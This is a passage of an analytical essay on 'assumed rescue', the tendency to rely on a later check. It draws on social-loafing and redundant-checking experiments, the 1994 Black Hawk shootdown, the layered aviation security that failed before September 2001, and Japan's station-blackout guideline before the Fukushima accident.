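Even when a task needs everyone's effort, people can do less than their share, which psychologists call social loafing. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, asked male students at Ohio State University to clap and shout as loudly as they could. In the first experiment, with 48 men, groups of six produced 40 percent of the sound pressure they would have if each man had matched his solo effort.

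Some of that loss came from poor coordination rather than reduced effort, because voices slightly out of step partly cancel one another. The second experiment separated the two causes. Its 36 men wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of shouting, so the researchers could make one man believe he was shouting with others when he was shouting alone. Men who thought they had one partner shouted at 82 percent of their solo intensity, and those who thought they had five shouted at 74 percent. Latané and colleagues concluded that reduced effort caused about half of the total loss and poor coordination the rest.

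These figures bear on the dispute over nuclear guards. In Sagan's model, one added guard reduces everyone's effort to 80 percent of the solo level, close to what the shouters did. But five added guards reduce it to zero, whereas the shouters with five imagined partners still gave 74 percent. Bunn's multiplier of 0.95 gives 77 percent for five added guards. The same paper describes an earlier rope-pulling experiment in which effort fell even less. People pulled at 90 percent of their solo strength when they believed one other person was helping, and at 85 percent when they believed two to six were. Both results favour models in which slackening levels off. But shouting for five seconds in front of an experimenter is very different from watching a fence all night, and boredom might make a guard's effort fall much further.

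People may loaf for reasons that have little to do with rescue. The shouters knew that nobody could measure their individual output in a group, so they could expect neither credit for trying hard nor blame for slacking. They may also have expected the others to slack and seen no reason to work hard on their behalf, which is almost the opposite of assumed rescue. FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)* adds that people reduce their effort when they feel their contribution is unnecessary. This explanation is the closest to assumed rescue, because the person expects the others to get the job done.

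### Checking after someone else, or after a machine

Loafing matters most for safety when people check one another's work. In *Check Mate*, a paper from a British consultancy, Watson and Sides observed that high-hazard industries trust two-person and independent checks despite a lack of evidence for them.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to monitor an automated system, which they could verify by opening two readings each time it acted. Half of them believed that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system, and that the experimenters would score only the team. Out of 144 occasions, people working alone fully checked an average of 112, and people with a partner checked 85. Each pair together covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone. If both partners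 had checked as often as people working alone and chosen their checks independently, they would have covered about 137.

The automation never failed in that experiment, so nobody could miss a fault. It did fail in Cymek's follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team score found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. People who shared the work but expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as solo workers, and their teams did better than one person. Having a partner therefore mattered less than whether anyone would see who had done the checking.

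Checks done one after the other gave different results. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to search simulated mammograms for a rare target, the letter E hidden in visual noise. In an experiment with 60 people, where neither inspector in a pair saw the other's marks, nobody loafed. Solo inspectors found about 40 percent of the targets. Pairs found 71 percent, slightly more than the 64 percent expected from two independent solo inspectors.

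In another experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. The marks were correct for three quarters of the session and then stopped, although targets remained. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on an image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for solo inspectors. Only the gap between first and second inspectors was statistically significant, so part of it may reflect extra effort by first inspectors, who knew that a colleague would see their work. After the marks stopped, second inspectors found about as many of the nine targets as solo inspectors did, and pairs again found more than either.

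Cymek also reviews earlier experiments that were less reassuring. Second checkers did substantially less when they had other tasks to do at the same time and could see a highly reliable partner's results. In a document-checking study, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a very reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. Second inspectors looking for flaws in a copper part did not slacken when the first had found only 66 percent of them. People apparently adjust their checking to how reliable they have found their partner to be. This is reasonable, but errors can get through when a usually reliable partner performs badly.

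The partner can also be a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search images of circuit boards for defects, some alone and some after a robot had supposedly inspected the boards. The robot marked all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the session and then missed five. People working with it found an average of 3.3 of those five, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups spent the same time searching and uncovered about the same area of each board. The researchers suggested that people kept looking after the robot had checked but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, an auditor who counts signatures or hours could miss the drop in attention.

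Automation researchers call this kind of inadequate monitoring "complacency". *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that it is more likely when the system is highly reliable, and that it affects experts as well as novices. A person can become complacent without feeling that the machine shares the duty. After 72 correct marks, they have good evidence that the robot works and may have stopped expecting to find mistakes.

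### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters, identified them as Hinds, a Soviet-designed type that Iraq used, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman made his own pass and radioed "Tally two", meaning that he could see two aircraft, but the lead pilot took this as confirmation. Each pilot then fired a missile. The wingman later told investigators that he had not positively identified the helicopters. He had expected to see Hinds because his leader had named them, and he had seen nothing to contradict it.

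The wingman knew the expected answer before he looked, like an inspector who sees the first inspector's marks, so his check was less likely to catch the mistake. Each pilot then treated the other's judgment as support for his own. The check would have been more independent if the wingman had named the aircraft type before hearing the leader's identification.

Assumed rescue explains only part of this. The lead pilot had misidentified the helicopters before his wingman said anything, and both pilots believed that no friendly helicopters were in the area. The pilots' reliance on each other helps to explain why the second look failed to correct the first, but even this explanation depends on their later accounts of a few seconds of flying.

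The crew of a radar aircraft controlling traffic in the area had been in contact with the helicopters earlier, yet none of them stopped the attack. One controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and another handled aircraft inside it. The helicopters had entered the zone but were still on the first controller's radio frequency, so each controller could regard them as the other's job. Scott Snook's study of the shootdown, *Friendly Fire* (2000), described this as diffusion of responsibility. Unlike the students in the seizure study, these controllers had training, assigned roles and a direct radio link to the fighters.

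### From people to institutions

The Black Hawk case still concerns individuals, although they worked inside an organisation with rules. An organisation differs from a bystander in several ways. The students in the seizure study had no instructions for an emergency and could not talk to one another, whereas a government agency has a legal mandate, a budget and lawyers, and can contact other agencies. If two agencies are unsure which should inspect a bridge, they can settle the question in writing. But if the law gives neither the power to close the bridge, it hardly matters how responsible their staff feel.

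Written boundaries can still leave responsibility diffused or missing. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count a party as responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. Suppose two factories pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do so. Either factory could have saved the fish alone, so both are responsible and responsibility is diffused. Now suppose a prisoner will be executed unless a clemency board and a governor both support mercy. If both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone, so under this definition nobody is responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap. Making the parties act in turn sometimes closes such a gap by giving the last one a decisive choice, but it does not do so here because mercy still requires both to agree.

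These logical definitions suggest different remedies, though they don't describe how officials behave. Naming one of two agencies as responsible may be enough when either could act alone, but when neither can, it achieves nothing unless the named agency also receives the necessary power.

The psychology of small groups applies most obviously to institutions through their committees, which are themselves small groups. Suppose that six members of a safety board are each uneasy about a missing test. Each sees no sign of concern from the others and says nothing, which is an example of pluralistic ignorance. The minutes then record no objection, and another organisation may take them as evidence that the experts were satisfied and mistakenly rely on the board's judgement.

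Loafing is also easier on a committee that signs its reports jointly, because outsiders cannot tell who read the file. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had helped review it. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman suspected that the number of reviewers was part of the reason, but he offered no evidence that any of them had slackened. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* cites an experiment with 140 people in 32 brainstorming teams, in which diffusion of responsibility helped to explain why team size affected loafing. This setting is somewhat closer to office work, but the teams still had only a few members and a short task.

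Reduced checking is most plausible when one organisation hands work to another. A ministry that receives a safety file with another agency's approval on the cover is like the second inspector who can see the first inspector's marks. Its staff are probably busy with other files too, and second checkers slackened most when they had other work to do. Cymek summarises interviews in which hospital staff described similar risks when two people check a drug dose: each feels less responsible, they skip the check when time is short, and they defer to whoever is senior. An organisation could hide the first result until the second checker has finished, or give each checker individual feedback.

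A contract can have the same result without changing what people feel. Each party does what the text requires, and a task in neither party's section goes undone. Staff may assume that anything missing from their own list is on the other side's. The federal departments that disagreed about moving hospital patients to airports before a hurricane had this kind of problem. A written boundary can make assumed rescue last longer, because an official who does nothing can point to the clause that seems to excuse the inaction.

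Diffusion of responsibility, meaning a weakened personal sense of duty, seems the least likely to carry over to organisations. It can still affect an employee who notices a problem and must decide whether to telephone another agency. Shared blame carries over more easily, since five agencies that expect to divide the criticism for a disaster each have less reason to prevent it. Organisations may also do the opposite of what bystanders do. Because agencies compete for budgets and public credit, two of them may both rush to take charge of a popular, visible problem.

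The design of an organisation can matter more than its size. Latané and colleagues contrasted Soviet collective farms with Israeli kibbutzim. Soviet peasants' private plots covered less than 1 percent of the country's farmland but produced 21 percent of its farm output by value, which suggests that peasants put little effort into the shared fields. Kibbutz members also pooled their work, yet their cows gave 21 percent more milk than the rest of Israel's cows. The two systems differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show what caused the difference in output.

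The checking experiments described here measured individuals, mostly students, in sessions of about an hour or two. None tested an organisation that had another as its backup. A direct test would compare how thoroughly an agency inspected before and after a second agency took on the same duty, while the first agency's staff and budget stayed the same. Historical cases rarely allow this comparison.

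## Relying on the next check in aviation security before September 2001

On 11 September 2001, 19 men from al Qaeda, the militant group led by Osama bin Laden, boarded four airliners at three American airports and hijacked them. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people.

Before the attacks, all 19 hijackers passed through a security system designed as defence in depth. The 9/11 Commission, which Congress created to investigate the attacks, found in its final report that every layer meant to stop a hijacking had serious flaws.

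The aviation security system is a possible case of assumed rescue because several organisations each ran part of it and could expect the others to catch what they missed. Much of the evidence about what they expected comes from sworn testimony by former officials and airline executives in the 9/11 Commission's *Public Hearing* (2004). This evidence is unusually direct, but the witnesses testified more than two years after the attacks, and most had reason to stress what others should have done.

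### Who ran the layers

The FAA wrote and enforced the security rules, although Congress had also told it to promote the aviation industry. Airlines had to carry out the rules, including those on passenger screening, and paid contractors to do most of the work. According to *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, Globe Security ran the Boston checkpoints for American Airlines Flight 11 and Huntleigh USA ran the one for United Airlines Flight 175. Argenbright Security screened passengers for American 77 at Washington Dulles and United 93 at Newark. Airports provided local police but had no authority over the checkpoints. The FBI, the CIA and the State Department supplied warnings about terrorists.

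The 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, a preliminary statement by its staff, lists seven layers:

1. intelligence
2. passenger prescreening
3. airport access control
4. passenger checkpoint screening
5. screening of checked baggage
6. cargo screening
7. onboard security

The hijackers had to get past four of these defenses: intelligence, prescreening, the checkpoint and onboard security. The staff considered baggage and cargo screening irrelevant to the plot. They were still investigating access control, but evidence including video from Dulles suggested that the hijackers had walked through the ordinary passenger checkpoints.

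### Waiting for a warning

The FAA depended on other agencies to find terrorists. It told them in writing what it needed to know, posted liaison officers to the FBI, the CIA and the State Department, and picked out 100 to 200 classified reports a day for closer reading. Very little of this material concerned terrorists inside the United States.

Cathal Flynn, who ran the FAA's security division from 1993 to 2000, told the 9/11 Commission that he had repeatedly pressed the FBI for more information. An FBI official answered, "If there is a threat to aviation, we will tell you." Flynn kept asking until he thought he was irritating the FBI, then left a colleague to continue. Claudio Manno, who headed the FAA's intelligence office in 2001, said he had been fairly confident that the FBI would pass on anything specific and credible. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo suggesting that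 the bureau look into terrorists' possible use of flying schools, but the FAA did not learn of it until well after the attacks.

The airlines relied on the FAA in much the same way. Gerard Arpey, the chief executive of American Airlines, said the government assessed the threat and designed the security system, and the airlines' job was to carry it out. Commissioner John Lehman accused Edmond Soliday, United's former head of security, of "childlike faith" in the government's ability to provide warnings. Soliday replied that the country had more people working in intelligence than United had employees, and that there were limits to what an airline could do without the government's authority. The airlines were therefore waiting for warnings from the FAA, which was waiting for them from the FBI.

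The FAA clearly expected the FBI to catch plots inside the country, which is the first condition for assumed rescue. Some evidence also supports the second condition, that the FAA did less as a result, because it tied many of its measures to specific warnings. The third condition is harder to apply. The FAA had asked the FBI whether it would help, and the FBI had promised to, but the FAA had not established whether the FBI was collecting the right information or would recognise its importance. Yet the 9/11 Commission reported that several of the FAA's top intelligence officials described the domestic threat as a serious blind spot. They seem to have known that the FBI was a weak safeguard and to have had no alternative.

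Flynn also expected airport security to help the intelligence agencies. He testified that good defences around an aircraft should force attackers to do extraordinary things that would draw the attention of intelligence officers and the police. But attackers could buy tickets and carry permitted pocketknives without doing anything extraordinary. The hijackers did have to learn to fly large aircraft, and the FBI agent in Phoenix was worried about flying lessons, but nobody passed his concern on to the FAA.

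### Choosing which passengers to examine

Prescreening had two parts. The first was a list of people whom airlines had to refuse or search more thoroughly. It had fewer than 20 names according to the staff statement, and the no-fly list had 12 according to the final report. TIPOFF, the State Department's list of known and suspected terrorists, had about 61,000 names, including those of two of the hijackers.

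Manno knew about TIPOFF, and his office could look up a name there, but only if an intelligence report had already supplied the name. The FAA put people on its own list when it had specific and credible information that they threatened aviation, and Manno said it relied on intelligence reports to identify the people it should worry about. He never asked for the whole TIPOFF list. Flynn said he had not heard of TIPOFF until the day before he testified.

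The FAA was waiting for other agencies to pick out the dangerous names, but it may be that nobody was doing so. In 1997 a presidential commission chaired by Vice President Al Gore had called on the FBI and CIA to provide their watchlists for prescreening, so the FAA had reason to ask what had happened to them. But Manno also gave practical reasons for keeping the list short. Many of the names were classified, and the agencies were reluctant to release those with no direct link to aviation. He doubted that airlines could have checked 61,000 names, since in 2004 they were struggling with about 3,500. Slade Gorton, another commissioner, pointed out that nobody had given the airlines the chance to try. If Manno was right about the airlines, the FAA might have kept a short list even if it had expected no help from other agencies.

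The second part was the Computer Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS), which airlines introduced in the late 1990s. It used reservation information to select passengers who might be a risk. The airline then had to scan a selected passenger's checked bags for explosives, or keep them off the aircraft until the passenger had boarded. The airline did not have to search the passenger or any hand luggage more closely, although selected passengers had their hand luggage screened further before the system was computerised.

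The 9/11 Commission's *The Four Flights*, another staff statement, says that nine of the hijackers were selected. The final report names ten, adding Mohamed Atta, whom the computer selected in Portland, Maine, when he checked in for a connecting flight to Boston. A check-in agent at Dulles, rather than the computer, selected two of the ten, the brothers Nawaf and Salem al Hazmi, because one had no photo identification and could not understand English, and because the agent found both suspicious. The table combines the final report with the staff's account of who checked bags, and counts Atta under American 11.

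| Flight | Hijackers | Selected by the computer | Selected by an agent | Selected but checked no bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| United 175 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| American 77 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| United 93 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

Prescreening therefore picked out more than half of the hijackers. For the four who checked no bags, their selection had no consequences at all.

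Flynn explained that the Gore commission had intended airlines to use CAPPS to choose which checked bags to examine until the country had enough explosives scanners. It needed at least 1,000, and each cost about $1 million before installation. He estimated that about $50 million a year was available, so buying them would take 20 years. The checkpoint needed no such selection, Flynn said, "because it is a 100 percent application," meaning that every passenger went through it.

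This is the clearest sign that one layer did less because of another. The 9/11 Commission's staff had heard similar testimony, that a primary reason for limiting what happened to selected passengers was officials' belief that the checkpoints worked. However, the Commission's final report gives different reasons for ending the extra screening of hand luggage. It says that officials were mainly concerned about discrimination and slowing passengers down, and also believed the main threat was a bomber who did not intend to die. It does not mention confidence in the checkpoints.

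The final report represents the Commission's considered view, while the staff described their earlier findings as initial, but the two accounts are compatible. Officials who wanted to avoid discrimination and delays would have found it easier to drop a search if they thought another layer of security would find any weapon. If that belief influenced them, they trusted the checkpoints too much, because government auditors had been publishing reports of serious weaknesses there for twenty years.

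Prescreening left the search for weapons to the checkpoint, but the staff there did not know which passengers the computer had selected. Flynn confirmed this when a commissioner asked how a selected passenger could have kept a knife, and the Dulles screeners later could not recall screening any selectees.

### The checkpoint and "common sense"

FAA guidelines barred knives with blades of four inches or longer from the cabin, along with guns, explosives and a few other items. For anything else, the FAA told airlines to use common sense. The airlines' trade associations put their interpretation of this in a checkpoint operations guide, which the FAA approved. The guide banned box cutters but allowed pocket utility knives with blades shorter than four inches, without explaining how to tell them apart. A supervisor at Boston's Logan Airport remembered the rule as allowing any knife with a blade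 under four inches.

The 9/11 Commission's staff concluded that this arrangement let both the FAA and the airlines "deny responsibility for making hard and most likely unpopular decisions". The airlines had written the guide and the FAA had approved it, so each could point to the other's role. Jane Garvey, who ran the FAA from 1997 to 2002, knew of no airline that had complained the guide was too lax.

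Shared blame is not quite the same as assumed rescue. Neither side had to believe that the other was keeping small knives off aircraft, because both knew that the guide allowed them. The FAA did not consider such knives menacing, most local laws allowed people to carry them, and metal detectors would have needed to be much more sensitive to find them. In 1993 a proposal to ban all knives failed because more false alarms would have made the queues longer. These reasons concern the hazard and the difficulty of dealing with it, and don't depend on another party's help.

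The airlines may have had a stronger reason to leave difficult decisions to the government. Federal law allowed them to refuse any passenger they thought might endanger a flight, and Bob Kerrey, a commissioner, asked why they had not used this power. Soliday said the power was weaker than it looked. After the attacks, he said, 38 United captains had refused to carry passengers they considered a threat. The passengers complained to the Department of Transportation, and United was sued, then told not to refuse passengers in this way again. He also recalled a Justice Department visitor warning him that the government would shut the system down as discriminatory if more than three people of the same ethnic origin were in line for additional screening.

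The screening was also poor. At Dulles, Majed Moqed and Nawaf al Hazmi each set off two metal detectors. A screener passed a hand-held detector over them and let them through without finding out what had caused the alarms. An expert who watched the video for the 9/11 Commission called the screener's work "marginal at best". But even if the screener had found a pocketknife with a three-inch blade, the rules would have allowed the passenger to keep it.

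The staff thought the hijackers had designed their plan to work however good the screeners were, and the fact that all 19 got through supports this view. If each had carried a banned weapon, and screeners had an independent 50% chance of finding each weapon, all 19 would have got through about once in 524,000 attempts. They probably succeeded because the rules permitted what most of them carried, so careful screeners would have been no more likely to stop them than careless ones.

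Some of the hijackers seem to have carried a banned item. Callers from two of the aircraft reported Mace or pepper spray, which the hijackers apparently used to drive people away from the cockpit. The 9/11 Commission's staff argued that a closer search of the selected passengers would have had a better chance of finding it. Soliday doubted that confiscating items would have stopped the attacks. He said the hijackers would have planned around any ban and could have taken over the aircraft "stark naked".

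### On board

An attacker who had boarded should still have faced a last layer of security on the plane, but by 2001 there was little of it. The FAA had 33 armed air marshals, and they travelled on domestic flights only on their way to or from international ones. The rules required crews to keep the cockpit door locked, but the doors were not strong enough to keep intruders out, and keys were widely available.

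Crews followed an FAA-approved plan called the Common Strategy, which dated back to at least the early 1980s. They were not to try to overpower hijackers, but to stall, give way where necessary, land as soon as possible and let the authorities on the ground take over. The plan assumed that hijackers wanted to bargain, usually for asylum or the release of prisoners. FAA training material did not cover what to do if hijackers became violent.

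Crews prepared less for a fight because they expected someone else to end a hijacking. At first this was a reasonable division of labour, like a hospital's reliance on the fire brigade, because police and soldiers were trained to deal with armed men and cabin crews were not. The FAA had also studied scores of hijackings and found that the longer they lasted, the more likely they were to end peacefully.

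The FAA later had reason to check whether this still held. Its security office had considered the possibility of suicide hijackings since at least March 1998. In 2000 the office sent airlines and airports about 700 copies of a CD-ROM presentation, in which it noted that hijackers who wanted to die in a spectacular explosion would probably prefer a domestic flight. It discounted the threat in the same presentation because the FAA had no indication that any group was considering such an attack. The Common Strategy stayed the same. From then on, the strategy met all three conditions for assumed rescue, because the FAA had identified the circumstances in which help on the ground would be useless and did not prepare crews for them.

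The strategy also weakened the other onboard protections. When officials discussed stronger cockpit doors in early 2001, the head of the pilots' union security committee said that he would open even a vault door if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck. Garvey said the FAA had delayed strengthening the doors because it worried about a sudden loss of cabin pressure, and no available door dealt with both that danger and hijackers. But she agreed that the policy of negotiation was also part of the explanation.

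The best evidence that the expectation affected behaviour comes from United 93. Its passengers learned during the flight what had happened to the other aircraft and tried to retake the plane, which kept it from reaching its target. By then they no longer had reason to think that the hijackers would land and negotiate. But they had also learned that they would probably die if they did nothing, so their decision to act doesn't show how much of their earlier restraint came from expecting help.

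### The military escort

If a hijacked plane stayed in the air, the FAA could ask for help from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). The request went up the FAA's chain of command, and an order then had to come down NORAD's. Fighters would follow five miles behind the plane and watch where it went. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* found that the protocol assumed that the aircraft would be easy to identify, that there would be time for both chains of command to act, and that the hijackers did not plan to use the aircraft as a missile.

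All three were wrong on 11 September. Someone on American 77 switched off its transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to controllers, and the controllers then lost the plane on radar as well. American 11 hit the World Trade Center about 32 minutes after its hijacking began, and United 175 hit it 17 to 21 minutes after its own hijacking began. The military learned of the first hijacking nine minutes before that plane crashed, and was not told about the other three before they crashed.

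Like the wireless set on the Titanic, the protocol could summon help, but not in time. NORAD had agreed only to escort a hijacked aircraft, so anyone who expected it to stop one had misunderstood the agreement. The two agencies also had little recent practice. According to the 9/11 Commission, the last hijacking that required air traffic controllers, FAA managers and the military to work together was in 1993. The protocol shows poor preparation for a new kind of attack, but there is no sign that the FAA spent less on checkpoints or crew training because it was counting on fighters, so evidence for the second condition is missing.

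### Other explanations

Fear of bombs explains much of the system's design, even if no one was relying on a later check to stop an attacker. The last major attack on an American airliner had been the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988. In 1995 police in Manila broke up a plot to smuggle explosives onto several aircraft, and the Gore commission then concentrated on bombs. Keeping a passenger's bags off the plane until he boarded, for example, protected only against a bomber who wanted to survive.

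The mistaken belief that hijackers wanted to survive weakened prescreening, the checkpoint, the crew's response and the military's plan together. If hijackers did want to survive, a small knife was not very dangerous, crews could safely cooperate, and an escort at a distance was enough. This was a common-mode failure of the kind that occurs when separate design teams share an idea of what is normal. The mistake about the hazard probably explains more of what went wrong than trust between the layers does.

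A long run without hijackings also made the hazard look smaller. No terrorist had hijacked an American airliner anywhere in the world since 1986, and one security official testified that the FAA thought it had won the battle against hijacking. That belief explains why so few marshals flew on domestic routes. It also encouraged reliance on the checkpoints, because many people in the system took the lack of hijackings as proof that screening worked, despite the published audits. Flynn denied that the FAA had become complacent, pointing to serious threats in the Pacific and to the explosion of TWA Flight 800, which long looked like a bombing.

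Airlines and passengers wanted shorter queues. The Transportation Department's inspector general told the 9/11 Commission that airlines had put great pressure on the government to control the cost of security and keep it from disrupting flights. In her May 2003 statement to the Commission, Garvey recalled that the country was "bedeviled by delays" and Congress was considering a passengers' bill of rights. Lehman accused the airlines of lobbying against air marshals, locked cockpit doors and effective fines. Flynn and Garvey agreed that airlines lobbied, but neither could name a measure the airlines had stopped them from taking. Cost and delay would have been reasons not to search hand luggage even if nobody had trusted the checkpoints, so they are a serious rival explanation for the limits on CAPPS.

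Slow rulemaking left known weaknesses in place. In 1996 Congress told the FAA to certify the companies that screened passengers, but the FAA had not finished the rule by September 2001. The FAA's years of trying to improve the checkpoints also complicate the claim that officials believed they worked. Officials may have thought screening was good enough to rely on while they improved it, or different officials may have held different views.

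Officials most often defended themselves by saying that nobody had given them a specific warning. The 9/11 Commission's staff had found no evidence that the FAA had credible and specific intelligence of a plot to hijack airliners in the United States and use them as weapons. But this defence partly describes assumed rescue, because the FAA was waiting for a warning that it expected the intelligence agencies to provide. After the FAA sent the Commission a rebuttal of earlier criticism, Kerrey complained that the agency had said "they didn't tell us" some 15 or 20 times in it, and asked why the FAA had not pushed harder.

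The FAA could not have answered every vague threat with emergency measures. Flynn said that in 1996 and 1997 the agency had raised everyday security instead of tightening and relaxing the rules with each new report. This plan was sensible if the permanent measures could stop the next attack, but they were mostly aimed at bombs. In the summer of 2001, when the intelligence agencies were extremely worried, the FAA warned airlines to be alert but made no major change to its defences against hijackers.

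The case for assumed rescue is strongest where the FAA waited for other agencies to identify threats, and where crews counted on help on the ground. It is plausible but disputed for CAPPS, and weak for the rules on knives. It is hard to say what the FAA would have done if it had trusted no one else, because it would still have been looking mainly for bombs.

### What changed afterwards

In November 2001 Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over passenger screening from the airlines. The FAA required stronger cockpit doors, and the government began checking the backgrounds of foreign students at flying schools. By January 2004 Manno's office, which had moved to the TSA, was receiving far more information from the FBI, and a new Terrorist Screening Center was combining the government's lists. Officials still did not automatically put every suspected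 terrorist on the no-fly list, since they also considered which group the person belonged to and what else they knew about the person.

Soliday told the 9/11 Commission that overall security had improved, but that in some areas screeners were not detecting significantly more than before. He thought the layers added on either side of the checkpoint made up for this, as backups do on an aircraft. That comparison works only if the layers fail independently. Al Qaeda had read about the weaknesses of the old system in public reports and had rehearsed on ordinary flights, so it could look for one plan that would defeat every layer.

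## Relying on help arriving in time at Japanese nuclear plants

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off grid power to Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant in north-eastern Japan owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The tsunami that followed flooded nearly all of the plant's emergency generators. Three of its six reactors melted down, and the authorities evacuated about 150,000 people.

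For two decades, Japanese officials had told designers in published guidance that they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, because someone could be expected to restore it. This guidance is better evidence that officials expected rescue than most of the testimony about aviation security, because they gave that expectation as the reason for their rule long before the accident.

### Why a reactor needs power after it shuts down

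A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Control rods stop the splitting within seconds, but the fragments are unstable and continue to give off radiation and heat, as Okamoto (2021) explains in *Discussion on Station Blackout*. Engineers call this decay heat. A standard approximation gives it as a fraction of full power, *t* seconds after the shutdown of a reactor that has run for *T* seconds:

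fraction = 0.0622 × [*t*<sup>−0.2</sup> − (*t* + *T*)<sup>−0.2</sup>].

A reactor that has run for a year produces heat equal to about 6 percent of full power one second after shutdown, 1 percent after an hour, 0.4 percent after a day and 0.2 percent after a week. Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi produced 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power. An hour after shutdown it would have been producing about 14 megawatts, enough to boil away roughly 20 tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces the water, its level drops below the top of the fuel. The fuel then overheats, its metal casing reacts with steam to form hydrogen, and eventually the fuel melts.

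The large pumps that cool a reactor run on alternating current. A plant normally takes this from the grid, and diesel generators start if the grid fails. When both are lost, the plant is in station blackout. The American Nuclear Society's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three cooling systems that can still work. An isolation condenser cools the reactor's steam by natural circulation once its valves are open, and the other two use that steam to drive a pump. Operators still need batteries to control these systems and read the instruments, so battery life largely determines how long they have to restore power.

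*Why was Introduction of Station Blackout Regulation Late?* (Miyasaka, 2021) describes an American computer analysis of a blackout at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose reactors resemble those at Fukushima. The analysts assumed that batteries would keep the cooling running for six hours. In the simulation, the water fell to the top of the fuel after about 15 to 17 hours, and the core began to melt about two hours later. Repairers would therefore have had most of a day, provided the batteries worked.

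### Guideline 27

Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission wrote the guides that officials used to review reactor designs. Guideline 27 in its 1990 guide required reactors to be able to shut down and stay cool during a "short-term" loss of all alternating-current power. In practice, reviewers took "short-term" to mean about 30 minutes. According to The Japan Times, a note to the guideline said that "no particular considerations are necessary" for a long-term loss, because the repair of transmission lines or emergency power systems "can be expected".

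After the accident, a commission spokesman told the newspaper that the guide was not binding. Kenzo Miya, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, disagreed, saying that utilities had to follow it to get permission for new plants.

Miyasaka, formerly of the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, dates the revised guide to 1991 and notes that the commission had carried the provision over unchanged from 1977. By 1991 France had tightened its rules, and the United States had issued a blackout rule in 1988. American plants had suffered four short blackouts between 1984 and 1990.

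The commission then set up a working group on blackouts. In October 1992 its secretariat asked utilities to explain in writing why a blackout of around 30 minutes was no problem and why they did not need to consider longer ones. The Japan Times reported that the secretariat had told them to "write a composition".

Parts of the replies survive. The government's Investigation Committee (2012) found, in *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, that Kansai Electric had said it could not firmly establish a basis for the 30-minute figure. TEPCO defended the figure, answering that the grid and the diesel generators were very reliable, that blackouts therefore added little to the risk of core damage, and that Japanese plants could in fact withstand a blackout of at least five hours. The working group's June 1993 report contained a passage very similar to TEPCO's answer.

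The Investigation Committee could not establish exactly what had happened twenty years earlier, and it acknowledged that the working group might have used TEPCO's text only as a reference and made its own judgement. The committee still said it was inappropriate for a regulator to have utilities write part of the report and supply the reasoning. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, apologised.

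Parliament's inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), was harsher and cited such a request as evidence of collusion. The commission attributed the request to the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the regulator at the time of the accident. If it meant the 1992 request, it named the wrong body, because NISA was founded in 2001.

The working group compared typical Japanese plants with the American rule and found that they passed, since those of Fukushima's type could last more than eight hours in a blackout. TEPCO already knew this from a study it had commissioned in 1989, and in 1990 it had written a battery life of eight hours, or ten for Unit 1, into the plant's emergency procedures. But the working group never discussed a blackout caused by an external event such as an earthquake. It also recommended blackout training and a separate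 risk estimate for each plant, but Miyasaka says everyone forgot this advice.

Guideline 27 clearly meets the first condition for assumed rescue, an expectation of help. It also meets the third, because the working group judged the repairers by their record in ordinary faults and did not ask whether they could work after a disaster that had disabled the grid and the generators together. The second condition, that the plant prepared less as a result, is harder to establish. Fukushima's batteries could last eight hours, sixteen times as long as the reviewers required, so the guideline did not determine how long the plant could cope. However, TEPCO had discovered this capacity in equipment it already owned, and neither the guideline nor the working group gave it any reason to add more.

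It is also unclear who the rescuer was. The commission was relying on another party, because it expected the utilities to make the repairs. At Fukushima, however, TEPCO owned the main transmission lines as well as the reactors, so the plant's managers were relying largely on colleagues elsewhere in the company. TEPCO's reliance on rescue was therefore partly overconfidence in itself.

### Who was supposed to plan for something worse

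A severe accident goes beyond what a plant's designers planned for and damages the core. In 1992 the Nuclear Safety Commission strongly recommended that utilities prepare for such accidents, but did not require them to. One of its panels had said the year before that operators should rely on their own "technical competency" and "expertise". The utilities prepared for accidents with internal causes, such as equipment failure and human error, but not for those caused by earthquakes or tsunamis.

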